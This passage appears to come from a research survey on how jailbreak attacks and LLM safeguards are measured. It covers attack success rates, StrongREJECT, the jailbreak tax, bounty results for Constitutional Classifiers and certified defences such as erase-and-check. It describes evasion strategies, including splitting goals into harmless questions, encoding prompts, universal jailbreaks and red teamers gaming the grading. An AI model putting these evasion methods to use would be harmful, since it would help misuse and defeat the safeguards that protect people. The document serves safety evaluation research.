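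Their experiments showed many such differences. Attacks in a single message succeeded 21.0% of the time on average, and the same text spread over several messages succeeded 24.1% of the time. The differences were larger for some individual models. Of the successful attacks on Claude 3 Opus, 41.7% worked only over several messages and 8.3% only in a single message. When the text was presented as pictures, attacks succeeded on average 16.4% of the time with one image and 28.4% with the same text divided among several. For Gemini 1.5 Flash, the difference was slightly in the opposite direction.

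Broomfield and colleagues also built a defence, the Structure Rewriting Guardrail. Safety training tends to work best on plain English, so a language model first rewrites the user's input as a plain English instruction. If the protected model refuses the rewritten instruction, the user gets the refusal. Otherwise the model answers the original input.

In tests on GPT-4o, the guardrail reduced the success rate of the two kinds of image attack that had worked best against the model from 44% to 6%. It also raised the share of harmless requests that the system wrongly refused from 13% to 17%. NeMo Guardrails, a widely used alternative, reduced the success rate to 7% but refused 42% of the harmless requests.

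These are good results, and they matter for misuse too, because attackers use unusual formats. If the rewriting always worked, developers could concentrate on which instructions a model should refuse and worry less about how users present them. They would still need to check whether the model refuses the right instructions, because a model that answers every harmful request in every format satisfies the condition above, since it never gives a safe response.

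Successful rewriting would also leave attackers free to use entirely different instructions, as Broomfield and colleagues acknowledge. For example, an attacker could split a goal into several questions. Each question is already harmless in plain English, so rewriting it would not reveal anything.

### Ordinary questions on the same subject

In *Does Safety Training of LLMs Generalize to Semantically Related Natural Prompts?*, Addepalli, Yerram and colleagues (2024) relaxed the requirement from the same meaning to a related one. They began with 100 harmful questions and used language models to write about 1,000 natural questions related to each. They neither instructed the models to write jailbreaks nor adjusted the questions based on what worked.

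GPT-4 gave an unsafe answer to at least one related question for 82% of the original questions, but to at least one paraphrase for only 41%. For GPT-3.5, the figures were 93% and 66%.

The success rates are high partly because one success in about 1,000 attempts is enough. In a separate test on GPT-4o, at least one related question worked for 89% of the originals, at least ten worked for 68%, and at least 100 worked for 8%. On average, 36 questions per 1,000 succeeded. The 89% figure is relevant to someone who can keep asking, while the average is more relevant to someone who would lose their account after a few attempts.

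Addepalli and colleagues also set a similarity condition, using a sentence encoder Enc:

1 − cos(Enc(x), Enc(x′)) < ε

On GPT-3.5, the success rate was close to 80% with a minimum similarity of 0.7, and it fell as the minimum rose. A researcher who insisted on near-identical meaning would therefore miss many questions that get unsafe answers.

But the answer to a related question may not give the attacker the information they originally wanted. In this study, the judge assessed the answer together with the new question, whereas the judge in Boreiko and colleagues' definition compares the answer with the original request. The results therefore apply better to an attacker who would accept any harmful answer on the subject than to one who needs a particular fact.

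The natural questions also remained effective against three defences, two that alter words in the prompt and one that removes words missing from a dictionary. Their success rate on GPT-3.5 fell from 95% to between 82% and 88%, while the rates for three established jailbreak methods fell to 21% or less. The defences work mainly against prompts that are unnatural or that stop working after a small change, so they are less effective against ordinary questions.

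### Fixed attack sets and adaptive attackers

Researchers often test a defence on a fixed collection of known attacks. This restricts the attacker even more than a similarity threshold does, because it allows only the inputs in the collection. A real attacker can find out what the defence blocks and try something else.

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested 12 published defences against attackers who adapted to them. The originally reported attack success rates were mostly near zero, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. On a selected subset, automated attacks succeeded 69% of the time, while human participants collectively succeeded every time. More than 500 people took part, so the human result shows what a large group can find, not how often one person would succeed.

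Most of the 12 defences address prompt injection, in which someone other than the user plants instructions in material the model reads. Only two mainly target jailbreaks, and adaptive attacks succeeded at least 96% of the time against both. Nasr and colleagues gave their automated attackers plenty of computing power, and sometimes full access to the model. Their results show that the defences can fail, but an ordinary user might need much longer to break them.

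### Repeating what the user supplied

If the prompt is unrestricted, an attacker can ask the model to repeat harmful text, the trivial case from Rando and colleagues. A judge that reads only the output would count this as a success. Banning requests for repetition would not solve the problem, because the attacker could instead ask the model to correct the text's spelling or shorten it. To tell whether the model has helped, researchers need to know what the attacker had beforehand.

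Glukhov and colleagues proposed a way to measure this in their 2024 paper. They call an attacker who wants a model to produce a forbidden output a security adversary, and one who wants to work out forbidden knowledge from the answers an inferential adversary. For the second, they compare the probability that the attacker assigns to the correct answer before the exchange, p₀, with the probability afterwards, p₁:

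leakage = p₁ · log(p₁ / p₀)

If an attacker starts by guessing among four options and ends up 90% sure of the right one, the leakage is 0.9 · log(0.9 / 0.25), or about 1.15 with natural logarithms. The factor p₁, here 0.9, keeps the leakage small when the attacker remains almost sure of a wrong answer. Without it, going from 0.1% to 0.9% would count as much as going from 10% to 90%.

When the model repeats the user's own text, p₁ equals p₀, so the leakage is log 1, which is zero. A split goal, by contrast, can produce a large leakage with no harmful output. Glukhov and colleagues tested this on hazardous biology questions, with a small language model attacking a larger one protected by filters. Splitting the questions produced an average leakage of 0.95, compared with 0.43 for PAIR, and triggered the filters less often. On chemistry questions the averages were 0.48 and 0.32, a difference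 that could easily be due to chance.

An attacker can save time as well as gain knowledge. A fraudster who asks for 500 versions of a deceptive email may learn nothing from them and still save days of work. Misuse uplift compares what the attacker can do with and without the strong model, so it can measure this saving if the task is to write 500 emails. Repeating a text the user already has provides no uplift of this kind either.

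## Measuring success when the original text no longer matters

Researchers can score an attack on a content safeguard by its input (how similar it is to an original text, how many edits it took, how fluent it is), by the output it gets, or by the effort it takes. For a jailbreak, the input measures lose most of their purpose once the attack no longer has to preserve meaning. Measures of output and effort still apply, but they can rank the same two defences in opposite orders.

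### Similarity, edits and fluency

A similarity filter counts a jailbreak only if the prompt is close to the original request. This excludes prompts that stray so far that the answer is no longer useful, but researchers can also identify those by looking at the answer.

In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers for the AI company Anthropic to block information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and paid outsiders to attack them (red teaming). They then tried a sample of the red teamers' prompts on a model with no safety training, which would not be expected to refuse. Only about 16% of the prompts produced an answer at least half as detailed as the model's answer to a direct question. Sharma and colleagues think the rate was low because the red teamers had changed what the questions meant to get past the classifiers.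 They detected this by scoring the answers, without using a similarity threshold.

The size of an edit can help predict the quality of the answer. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared 28 jailbreaks and found that those adding more tokens to the prompt tended to reduce the model's accuracy more. The rank correlation was 0.69, where 1 means that two rankings are identical and −1 that they are reversed. The prompts' perplexity, a measure of fluency, had no significant correlation with the loss of accuracy. A long addition is therefore a sign that the answer may be poor, but it is not a reason to disregard a good answer.

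These measures still matter where a service uses them to block prompts, or where people read the altered text.

### Counting every non-refusal as a success

Many early jailbreak studies counted an attack as successful if the model did not refuse. The crudest method was to search the answer for typical refusal phrases and count everything else as a success. This inflates the measured success rate because a model can comply without saying anything useful.

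In *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) tried to reproduce a published attack that translated requests into Scots Gaelic. The attack had a reported success rate of 43% against GPT-4, but the answers they got were mostly empty or incoherent.

They built a benchmark, StrongREJECT, with 313 prompts in six categories that the major model providers all prohibit. A language model acts as judge. It decides whether the answer is a refusal, and rates how specific and how convincing it is on scales from 1 to 5, which the software converts to run from 0 to 1. The score is

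score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

where "refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise. A refusal therefore scores 0, and so does an answer with the lowest rating on both scales.

To test the judge, Souly and colleagues paid five people to rate 1,361 answers and treated the median rating as correct. Some of the answers came from a model without safety training, because few of the jailbreaks had worked on the other three models. The table compares several automatic methods with the human ratings. Scores run from 0 to 1, and a positive bias means the method overrated the attacks. The last column shows how well each method's ranking of the jailbreaks used on GPT-3.5 Turbo matched the human ranking.

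| Method | What it checks | Bias | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| String matching | Phrases typical of a refusal | +0.48 | −0.39 |
| Yes-or-no prompt | Whether the model refused | +0.35 | −0.29 |
| GPT-4 Judge | How harmful the answer is | +0.21 | 0.16 |
| PAIR's judge | Whether the answer breaks ethical, legal or safety guidelines | +0.15 | 0.25 |
| OpenAI's moderation service | Whether the service flags the answer | −0.16 | −0.10 |
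| HarmBench | Whether a trained classifier finds the answer harmful | +0.01 | 0.82 |
| StrongREJECT | Refusal, specificity and persuasiveness | +0.01 | 0.85 |

The negative correlations are a worse problem than the bias because they mean that string matching tended to rank less useful jailbreaks above more useful ones. If it had overrated every attack by the same amount, the ranking would still have been correct.

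Two further experiments suggest why. Souly and colleagues applied 37 jailbreaks to harmful questions and gave them to the model without safety training, which would have answered anyway. They also applied the jailbreaks to harmless exam questions and gave those to GPT-4o. In both experiments, the jailbreaks that best prevented refusals tended to reduce answer quality the most. A method that counts only refusals therefore overrates these jailbreaks, because it misses the drop in quality.

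Most of the 37 jailbreaks scored poorly on StrongREJECT. But when Souly and colleagues took the best jailbreak for each prompt, the average score was at least 0.95 on all three models they tested. This average is more relevant to an attacker who can try many methods and recognize a good answer.

However, a high score doesn't show that the model's answer contained rare knowledge. Souly and colleagues chose questions that a person with internet access could write good answers to within an hour, partly so that publishing the answers would be safe.

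### When the judge is wrong

Using a language model as judge instead of string matching introduces other errors. Rando and colleagues point out that attackers may be able to fool the judge as well as the model. People also struggle to judge some answers, since a reader without the relevant training can't tell whether instructions for a weapon would work.

They also warn about defences that resemble the judge. Suppose a model gives 100 harmful answers and an output filter blocks 80 of them. If the judge is the same model as the filter, it will probably miss the same 20. The reported success rate would then be zero, although 20 harmful answers got through. A judge that also misses a fifth of harmful answers, but independently of the filter, would find about 16 of those 20, so it would be useful for testing this filter even though it is no more accurate than the first judge.

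Red teamers can exploit a judge too. Sharma and colleagues obtained answers from a model without safety training and used another language model to turn them into checklists of key points. They then compared each red teamer's answer with the checklist and counted the attack as successful on a question if the answer scored at least half the average for the model without safety training. This test is more demanding than asking whether an answer seems harmful, because it compares the answer with what the attacker could have got without safeguards.

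The red teamers still found ways around it. Some asked harmless-looking questions on a related subject, and others got the model to produce very long answers, which were likely to mention some of the points on the checklist. Sharma and colleagues believe many of the high-scoring answers were much less helpful than their scores implied, and they concluded that the attackers had mostly beaten the grading rather than the classifiers.

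The red teamers had a reason to exploit grading errors because their bounties depended on the score. Someone who wants to build a weapon gains nothing from a long answer that happens to match a checklist. These exploits therefore probably made the classifiers look weaker than they were, although Sharma and colleagues say the grading could also miss harmful answers.

### The jailbreak tax

The best test of an answer is whether it is correct, but correctness is hard to check for harmful questions. Researchers may lack the expertise, and they usually don't have an unguarded version of the same model for comparison.

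*The Jailbreak Tax* (Nikolić, Sun and colleagues, 2025) avoided both problems by making models refuse harmless biology and maths questions with known answers. The researchers gave some models a standing instruction not to answer questions on the subject, and trained others further to refuse them. They also reworded maths problems to mention things like bombs, which triggered the model's existing safety training. As a control, they reworded the same problems to mention odd but harmless things such as unicorns.

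They then tried eight jailbreaks and measured the jailbreak tax, the share of a model's normal accuracy that it loses when jailbroken:

jailbreak tax = (BaseUtil − JailUtil) / BaseUtil

BaseUtil is the share of questions the model gets right before the researchers make it refuse. JailUtil is the share of its answers that are correct when it is jailbroken, not counting refusals. For example, the open model Llama 3.1 70B normally solved 93.9% of a set of primary-school maths problems. A tax of 91% would cut that to about 8%.

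The tax varied widely between attacks. PAIR, which uses a language model to reword requests, reduced the model's accuracy in maths by up to 92%. Attacks that retrained the model, or filled the prompt with examples of it answering such questions, reduced accuracy very little. On Claude 3.5 Haiku, PAIR and a related attack got answers to more than 99% of the reworded problems, but accuracy fell by as much as 26% under some attacks.

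There was no clear relationship between an attack's success rate and its tax, so neither figure can replace the other. Because JailUtil leaves out refusals, an attacker's overall chance of a correct answer is

success rate × BaseUtil × (1 − jailbreak tax)

Suppose a model normally gets every question right. A jailbreak that always gets an answer but has a tax of 80% gives the attacker a correct answer 20% of the time. A jailbreak that works on only 40% of attempts but has no tax gives a correct answer twice as often. A study that reported only success rates would rank the first jailbreak higher.

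PAIR was also one of the best attacks in the tests by Souly and colleagues. The two results are compatible because the tests measured different things. StrongREJECT rates how specific and convincing an answer is, and a wrong answer can be both. Rewording a maths problem can also lose a number that the model needs, whereas a general request for harmful advice may lose much less when reworded.

Zhu and colleagues at Anthropic tested newer models on five sets of multiple-choice questions, mostly about biology. They didn't change the models' safety training, and they applied jailbreaks to harmless questions. Since an attacker would try to get the best answer from a jailbroken model, they combined each jailbreak with ten ways of asking the question and kept the best result. Their formula is equivalent to the jailbreak tax, except that it includes refusals.

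Averaged over all 28 jailbreaks, Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its normal accuracy. Claude Opus 4.6, a more capable model, lost only 7.7% when allowed the most reasoning before answering. The table shows both models' average accuracy with and without jailbreaks.

| Question set | Haiku 4.5: normal | Haiku 4.5: jailbroken | Relative loss | Opus 4.6: normal | Opus 4.6: jailbroken | Relative loss |
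|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 64.6% | 39.1% | 39.5% | 92.4% | 87.3% | 5.5% |
| WMDP Bio | 82.2% | 55.1% | 33.0% | 89.9% | 87.8% | 2.3% |
| VCT Text | 47.9% | 32.7% | 31.7% | 71.9% | 67.4% | 6.3% |
| ProtocolQA | 53.7% | 37.5% | 30.2% | 66.7% | 66.7% | 0.0% |
| CloningScenarios | 57.6% | 39.7% | 31.1% | 97.0% | 73.2% | 24.5% |

Most of the remaining loss for Opus 4.6 comes from CloningScenarios. Its average loss on the other four sets is only about 3.5%.

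The loss tended to be larger on questions that required more reasoning. Averaged over all the models, the relative loss was 21.8% on GPQA Diamond, where reasoning before answering helps most, and 12.0% on WMDP Bio, which mainly tests recall. Zhu and colleagues call this pattern only suggestive because it rests on five sets of questions that also differ in other ways. Nikolić and colleagues had found that the loss was no larger on harder maths problems.

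The studies also found different effects of model size. In the earlier one, the tax was about as high for the largest Llama model as for the smaller ones. The choice of attacks may explain much of the difference. Of the 28 jailbreaks in the newer study, 19 hide the question in a code, and better models are better at decoding it. The highest taxes in the earlier study came from attacks that reword the prompt with a language model. If the rewording removes part of the question, even a capable model can't recover it.

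This gives the attacker a reason to preserve some of the meaning, since a prompt that no longer conveys the question usually won't get the answer. But the tax already measures lost answers, and a similarity filter would also exclude prompts written in code that get good answers.

An attack can get past a strong classifier with little loss of accuracy. Zhu and colleagues tested this with an automated attack on Anthropic's classifiers. It got between 92% and 100% of 25 harmful biology prompts past them, depending on the model, with an accuracy loss below 5%. Versions of the attack that evaded the classifiers better did not lose more accuracy.

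The tax may be higher when a model uses tools on a long task. In a preliminary test of nine jailbreaks on such tasks, a version of Opus 4.6 without safety training lost an average of 40%. But Zhu and colleagues had adapted the jailbreaks only roughly to this setting, and the models often reverted to plain text that a monitor could have caught.

All of these models belong to one family, and the harmless biology questions are only a proxy for a dangerous attacker's requests. Most of the 28 jailbreaks also fail against current classifiers. But the results still support the researchers' advice that safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use) should not count on jailbreaks making a model much less capable. The researchers also advise developers to test the particular combination of model, jailbreak and task.

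### The same 1,000 attempts under four measures

An invented example shows how much the choice of measure can matter. Researchers apply ten jailbreaks to each of 100 harmful requests and give all 1,000 resulting prompts to two systems. Four of the jailbreaks keep the prompt similar to the original request and six do not.

Defence A is a model trained to leave out dangerous details. It often answers, but vaguely. Defence B is a filter that recognizes and blocks most requests in their usual form. When an unfamiliar prompt gets past the filter, the model behind it answers in full.

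| What counts as a successful attack (invented figures) | Defence A | Defence B | Which looks safer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model does not refuse | 400 | 200 | B |
| A judge finds the answer harmful, and the prompt is similar to the request | 150 | 15 | B |
| A judge finds the answer harmful, whatever the prompt | 250 | 180 | B |
| The answer has at least half the useful detail of an unguarded answer | 40 | 150 | A |

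Counting only prompts that stay similar to the original makes Defence B look ten times as safe as Defence A, because B is good at blocking those prompts. Without the similarity condition, B's advantage is much smaller, but the judge still counts A's vague answers as harmful. An attacker who needs useful instructions would get them almost four times as often from B as from A.

Which result matters depends on the payload. If the attacker only wants to embarrass the developer with an offensive screenshot, a vague but nasty answer may be enough, and B is safer. The last row matters if the attacker wants help with a weapon.

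### Time, queries and breadth

Even useful answers are a limited threat if they take too long to get. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) proposes measuring how many harmful requests a red teamer can get answered in a given time. A judge grades each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as much help as an unguarded model would give).

This produces E(r), the time it takes to evade the safeguards for r requests. If an attacker would otherwise make Q requests a day, the total time for r requests is

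r/Q + E(r)

For example, suppose a project requires 100 requests, and an attacker with an unguarded model would make ten a day, so the project takes ten days. If evading the safeguards takes another 25 days, the attacker needs 35 days to have the same chance of success. The developer then has to estimate how many attackers would give up before that.

Clymer and colleagues put these estimates together as

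risk = a · D · ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here, a is the expected number of attempts, D is the expected damage if one succeeds, p(t) is the chance of success after spending time t, and f(t) describes how long attackers are willing to spend. Subtracting the risk without the AI system gives the risk the system adds.

The spammers in the early research weighed the cost of an edit against the value of getting a message through. This calculation is similar, but it counts the attacker's time, regardless of how much the prompt changes. It can also include the time lost to account bans. Clymer and colleagues suggest telling red teamers when the service would have banned them and adding the time needed to get a new account.

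They describe their calculation as a toy model with very uncertain inputs. It assumes, for instance, that attackers make the same requests in the same order as they would with an unguarded model. It is also hard to apply to harms that require only a few requests.

How quickly E(r) grows depends on whether each request needs its own jailbreak. If every request takes two hours to jailbreak, 100 requests take 200 hours. A universal jailbreak works on most or all questions in a subject, so an attacker who spends 30 hours finding one needs almost no extra time for the other requests. Anyone else who gets the method can skip the 30 hours.

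The attack success rate can therefore be misleading. A safeguard may have failed completely even if only one attempt in 100,000 succeeds, because that one success could be a universal jailbreak. In the invented example above, suppose 90 of Defence B's 150 useful answers came from the same jailbreak. That jailbreak works on 90 of the 100 requests, so an attacker who knows about it can ignore the other nine jailbreaks.

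Sharma and colleagues designed their red teaming around universal jailbreaks. They invited 405 people, of whom an estimated 183 actively participated, and offered up to $15,000 for a method that got the model to answer ten questions about weapons. Participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours, but this figure relies partly on self-reports and could plausibly be anywhere from 3,242 to 7,417.

None of the 113 reports answered all ten questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model. When answers had to match that model's level of detail, no report answered more than five questions, and no participant answered more than six across all their reports.

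Sharma and colleagues use the best participant's result to illustrate what might happen in a project with many steps. If an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step, the chance of getting one at all ten steps is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. The calculation assumes that the steps are independent and equally difficult, which is doubtful. At the lower standard, only four reports answered the hardest question to jailbreak, while more than 30 answered the easiest. An attacker might also manage with partial answers, or find the missing ones elsewhere.

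Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, tested the next generation of these classifiers with eight questions. They counted a method as a high-risk vulnerability if it got the model to answer more than five questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers. The table gives the results for four systems.

| System | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts | Ordinary traffic refused |
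|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers (previous generation) | 695,000 | 13 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads the prompt and answer together | 226,000 | 2 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| A cheap classifier that passes suspicious cases to a better one | 569,000 | 5 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Production version | 198,000 | 1 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The production version also uses two stages, but the first reads the protected model's internal activity. In an estimated 1,736 hours of red teaming, nobody found a method that got the model to answer all eight questions with at least half the normal detail. Red teamers had found four such methods against the previous generation, after an average of 27 hours.

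The improvement is plausible, but there are too few vulnerabilities to tell how large it is. If the production version were as weak as the previous generation, one would expect about 3.7 vulnerabilities in 198,000 attempts. Even if the attempts were independent, there would be roughly a 12% chance of finding one or none. The questions and bounties also changed between some of the tests.

Bounty results also provide little evidence about better-equipped attackers. Experts outside the programme used automated tools and a lot of work to find universal jailbreaks for the third system in the table. Zhu and colleagues' automated attack is further evidence that months of human red teaming can miss an effective method.

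The time an expert needs to jailbreak a model is easier to understand than a rate per thousand attempts, and the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, has used it to compare safeguards. Davies (2025) reported in the talk *State of Jailbreaks* that this time had risen from ten minutes to seven hours for some models within six months. This seems to be the same improvement that the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* describes as roughly 40-fold. The Institute still bypassed every system it tested.

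A single jailbreak time for a whole model would hide large differences between subjects. Davies describes a model that took about five hours to jailbreak for a narrow category of biological misuse, but only about ten minutes for other harmful requests. He attributes the improvement in safeguards to developers' effort and investment, not to the models becoming more capable.

### Wrongly blocked requests

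A system that refuses everything would score perfectly on all of these measures. Rando and colleagues therefore say that any evaluation has to consider whether the system is still useful, even though usefulness is partly subjective.

The first version of Constitutional Classifiers withstood thousands of hours of red teaming, but it would have refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Anthropic's chatbot service, too many for practical use. Sharma and colleagues then built a version to block chemical weapons content that raised the refusal rate by only 0.38 percentage points. It blocked more than 95% of a set of automated jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for the model's safety training alone. But the red teamers had attacked the first version, so their results don't show how well the second would withstand human attackers.

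For the production version, Cunningham and colleagues report a refusal rate of 0.05%. Out of a million ordinary requests, this system would block about 500, whereas the first one would have blocked 440,000. Some of the blocked requests may be harmful, so the number wrongly blocked is probably somewhat lower.

Researchers can compare defences fairly by first setting them to the same refusal rate. In several tests, Cunningham and colleagues adjusted the classifiers to refuse 0.1% of a public collection of chatbot conversations, then compared how well they stopped attacks. Otherwise, a developer could make a defence look better just by making it stricter.

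An average over all traffic can still hide a problem for particular users. Sharma and colleagues found that their second version increased refusals more noticeably for harmless chemistry questions. A chemist may therefore be refused far more often than the average user.

GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* recommends that developers report how often they block harmless prompts, how easily people can bypass their safeguards and how well the model performs after a bypass. This would cover false positives, attacker effort and the jailbreak tax. The paper also recommends separate results for each major way of offering a model, because the same model may have different safeguards on different platforms.

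Simple refusal rates can still be informative when nobody is trying to evade the safeguards. An attacker hardly needs a jailbreak if a model answers most dangerous questions when asked directly. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* found that the least cautious model refused fewer than 10% of dangerous biology questions, while the most cautious refused almost all.

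The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* says developers should state what their safeguards must prevent, which attackers they have in mind and what they are assuming before they choose a measure. They then describe the safeguards, collect evidence that these work, plan regular reassessments, and decide whether the evidence and the plan are good enough. The evidence can include red teaming, automated attacks and tests on existing prompt sets, and outsiders should help gather or review it. A developer following these steps could use a similarity score if the stated requirement called for one, but a requirement to stop people getting help with cyberattacks does not.

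## Certificates that cover a neighbourhood of the input

Red teaming can miss an effective attack, as it did with Anthropic's classifiers. A certificate does not depend on anyone finding the attack, because it is a proof about every input in a stated set. In most published certificates, this set, called the perturbation set, contains the altered versions of one starting input, up to some limit. An attacker who has to keep the original meaning may have trouble getting outside the set, but a misuse attacker can write something else.

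### How randomized smoothing works

Direct proofs about large neural networks are rarely feasible. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, therefore proved something about a vote instead. Randomized smoothing works with any image classifier f and has three steps:

1. Make many copies of the picture x and add random noise to each copy. The noise follows a normal distribution with strength σ.
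2. Let f classify every noisy copy.
3. Return the class with the most votes.

If an attacker's change to x is small compared with the noise, a noisy copy of the altered picture could almost as easily have come from the original. The classifier gives a noisy copy the same label whichever picture it came from, so the two pictures must get similar votes.

Cohen and colleagues worked out the worst case. If the winning class gets a share p_A of the votes and the runner-up gets p_B, the winner stays the same for every change with an ℓ2 distance below

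R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a point on the standard normal curve. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) is about −1.28. With σ = 0.5 and a vote of 90% to 10%, R is about 0.64. A change of size 0.5 could reduce the winner's share to 61% at worst, so the answer would stay the same.

Nobody can calculate the vote shares exactly, so the software classifies a large sample of noisy copies and estimates the shares cautiously. The certificate therefore holds with a chosen high probability.

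On the ImageNet photographs, Cohen and colleagues certified correct answers for 49% of test images at a distance of 0.5, 37% at 1 and 12% at 3. A distance of 1 is enough to change one pixel by 255 brightness levels or 1,000 pixels by 8 levels each. Stronger noise allows certificates at larger distances but makes pictures harder to recognize. The classifier for a distance of 0.5 correctly classified 67% of unaltered photographs, compared with only 44% for the classifier for a distance of 3.

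Cohen and colleagues proved that for any change larger than R, some classifier with the same vote shares would give a different answer. Enlarging the set therefore requires more information about the classifier or another kind of noise, not just better mathematics. The certificates for rotation and blur described earlier cover differently shaped sets, but they also start from a given picture.

### Replacing and hiding words

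Software can't add a little noise to a word, so text versions of the method change whole words. In *SAFER*, Ye, Gong and Liu (2020) randomly replaced the words of a text with similar ones and took a vote over the results. They assumed an attacker who may replace any number of words, but only with synonyms from a fixed table.

Each word has a list of possible random replacements, and a word and its synonyms have largely the same list. If the attacker swaps a word for a synonym, most of the random copies could therefore have come from either version. Let qᵢ be the smallest overlap between the list for word i and the list for any of its synonyms. The attacker can then change each class's share of the vote by at most

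Q = 1 − q₁ · q₂ · … · qₙ

The certificate holds if the winner's lead is more than 2Q. If four words in a sentence have synonyms and each overlap is 95%, Q is 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 0.185, so the lead must be more than 37 percentage points.

With BERT, Ye and colleagues certified correct answers for 87.35% of the film reviews in their test, a strong result for the stated set. The attack by Jin and colleagues had reduced an unprotected BERT model's accuracy to 20.1%. With a simpler network, however, Ye and colleagues could certify only 24.92% of Amazon product reviews.

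Ye and colleagues build the meaning-preservation rule into this certificate. They expect every text in the set to mean the same as the original, but their synonym table comes from word vectors, so the set probably includes some texts that don't. The set also excludes any paraphrase that rearranges a sentence.

Masking does not need a synonym table. The software randomly hides most of the words in each copy of the input, runs the classifier on what remains, and takes a vote across the copies. *RobustMask* (2025) applies this idea to search rankings. It relies on a heavily masked copy being unlikely to contain all the words an attacker has changed.

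Suppose a text has 100 words and each copy keeps ten. If an attacker replaces five words, the chance that a copy contains none of them is

C(95, 10) / C(100, 10) ≈ 58%

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. These copies get the same votes as before, so the attacker can influence at most the other 42%. The original winner is safe if it had more than 92% of the vote. If the attacker replaces seven words, about 53% of the copies contain a change, and even a unanimous vote is not enough for a certificate. Keeping only five words per copy would raise the limit from six changed words to twelve, but the classifier would have even less to read.

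*Text-CRS* (Zhang, Hong and colleagues, 2023) extended smoothing from replacing words to also reordering, inserting and deleting them. It used a different kind of noise for each operation and reported an average certified accuracy of 81.7% on news and reviews. Unlimited use of these operations could turn any text into any other, but the certificates cover only a limited amount of each. Zhang and colleagues concentrated on changes to individual words, not on rewriting whole sentences.

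### How small a neighbourhood is

Some illustrative arithmetic shows how little a neighbourhood covers. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the number of possible strings of 30 tokens is

50,000³⁰ ≈ 9.3 × 10¹⁴⁰

The neighbourhood of one of these strings, allowing up to five substitutions, contains about 4.5 × 10²⁸ strings. If only one string in 10⁶⁰ were harmful, there would still be about 9.3 × 10⁸⁰ harmful strings. Covering them all would take at least 2 × 10⁵² neighbourhoods, even if no two overlapped and none contained a harmless string.

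Nearly all the strings are gibberish, so these numbers do not measure an attacker's chances. It matters more whether a neighbourhood includes the texts people would actually write. Someone who rewords a 30-token request can easily change more than five tokens, and someone who asks for the same thing in a different way may change all of them.

Smoothing can also produce a certificate for each new input, so nobody has to prepare 10⁵² neighbourhoods in advance. But this certificate guarantees only that the filter gives the input and its neighbours the same answer. If the filter wrongly passes a new threat by a wide margin, the certificate guarantees that it will pass close variants too. Certifying that the answer is correct requires knowing the input's correct label, and researchers have such labels only for their test sets.

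### Erasing what the attacker added

*Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) presents a certificate for attacks that add a string to a harmful prompt. The certificate limits only the length of the string, which can be obvious gibberish.

Their procedure, erase-and-check, uses an ordinary filter that labels prompts harmful or safe. The procedure runs the filter on the whole prompt, then on the prompt without its last token, then without its last two, and so on until it has removed d tokens. If the filter labels any of these versions harmful, the procedure rejects the prompt.

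The proof is short. Suppose the filter recognizes a harmful prompt P, and an attacker adds a string a of at most d tokens to the end. One of the shortened versions is then exactly P, so the procedure rejects the attack. If the filter is not entirely predictable, the same reasoning gives

Pr[procedure rejects P + a] ≥ Pr[filter flags P]  for every a of at most d tokens

Researchers can therefore measure the certified detection rate by testing the filter on plain harmful prompts, without running any attacks. A filter based on the language model Llama 2 recognized 92% of 520 harmful prompts. Kumar and colleagues tested a smaller classifier, DistilBERT, on 120 prompts, and it recognized all of them. They had trained it on other prompts from the same collection, AdvBench, so it may do worse on harmful prompts written in another style.

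The guarantee covers only harmful prompts that an attacker wants to pass off as safe. Kumar and colleagues saw little point in certifying harmless prompts, since users have no reason to make their own harmless prompts look harmful. This restriction suits misuse well and allows a stronger guarantee.

A two-sided certificate guarantees that the answer won't change in either direction, so smoothing uses a majority vote. If an attacker adds 20 tokens and the procedure checks the full prompt and 20 shortened versions, only one of these 21 texts is sure to be the original harmful prompt. A majority vote could therefore go 20 to 1 in the attacker's favour, while erase-and-check needs to flag only one text. Kumar and colleagues prove that a majority vote over these versions can certify additions of at most d/2 tokens.

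Checking many versions gives the filter more chances to reject a harmless prompt by mistake. Even so, the system based on Llama 2 accepted 97% of harmless prompts when it erased up to 20 tokens from the end, and the one based on DistilBERT accepted 98%.

The running time is more of a problem when the attacker can put the extra tokens anywhere. The DistilBERT version took about 0.3 seconds per prompt for one continuous block of up to 30 tokens, but 28 seconds for just six scattered tokens, because the procedure has to try every combination of up to six tokens.

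Even if the addition goes at the end, the perturbation set is enormous. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴ possible 20-token additions, far more than the number of strings in the earlier neighbourhood. But every text in the set begins with the same prompt, P. If an attacker rewords P, erasing tokens cannot restore the original wording, so the guarantee for P no longer applies.

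The theorem does not ensure that the filter will also recognize the reworded prompt. If the filter does, a new guarantee covers additions to the new wording. Kumar and colleagues leave changes to the harmful prompt itself for future research. An attacker who can choose any prompt can also start with one that the filter misses, such as one of the 8% of test prompts that the Llama 2 filter did not flag.

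### A vote over damaged prompts

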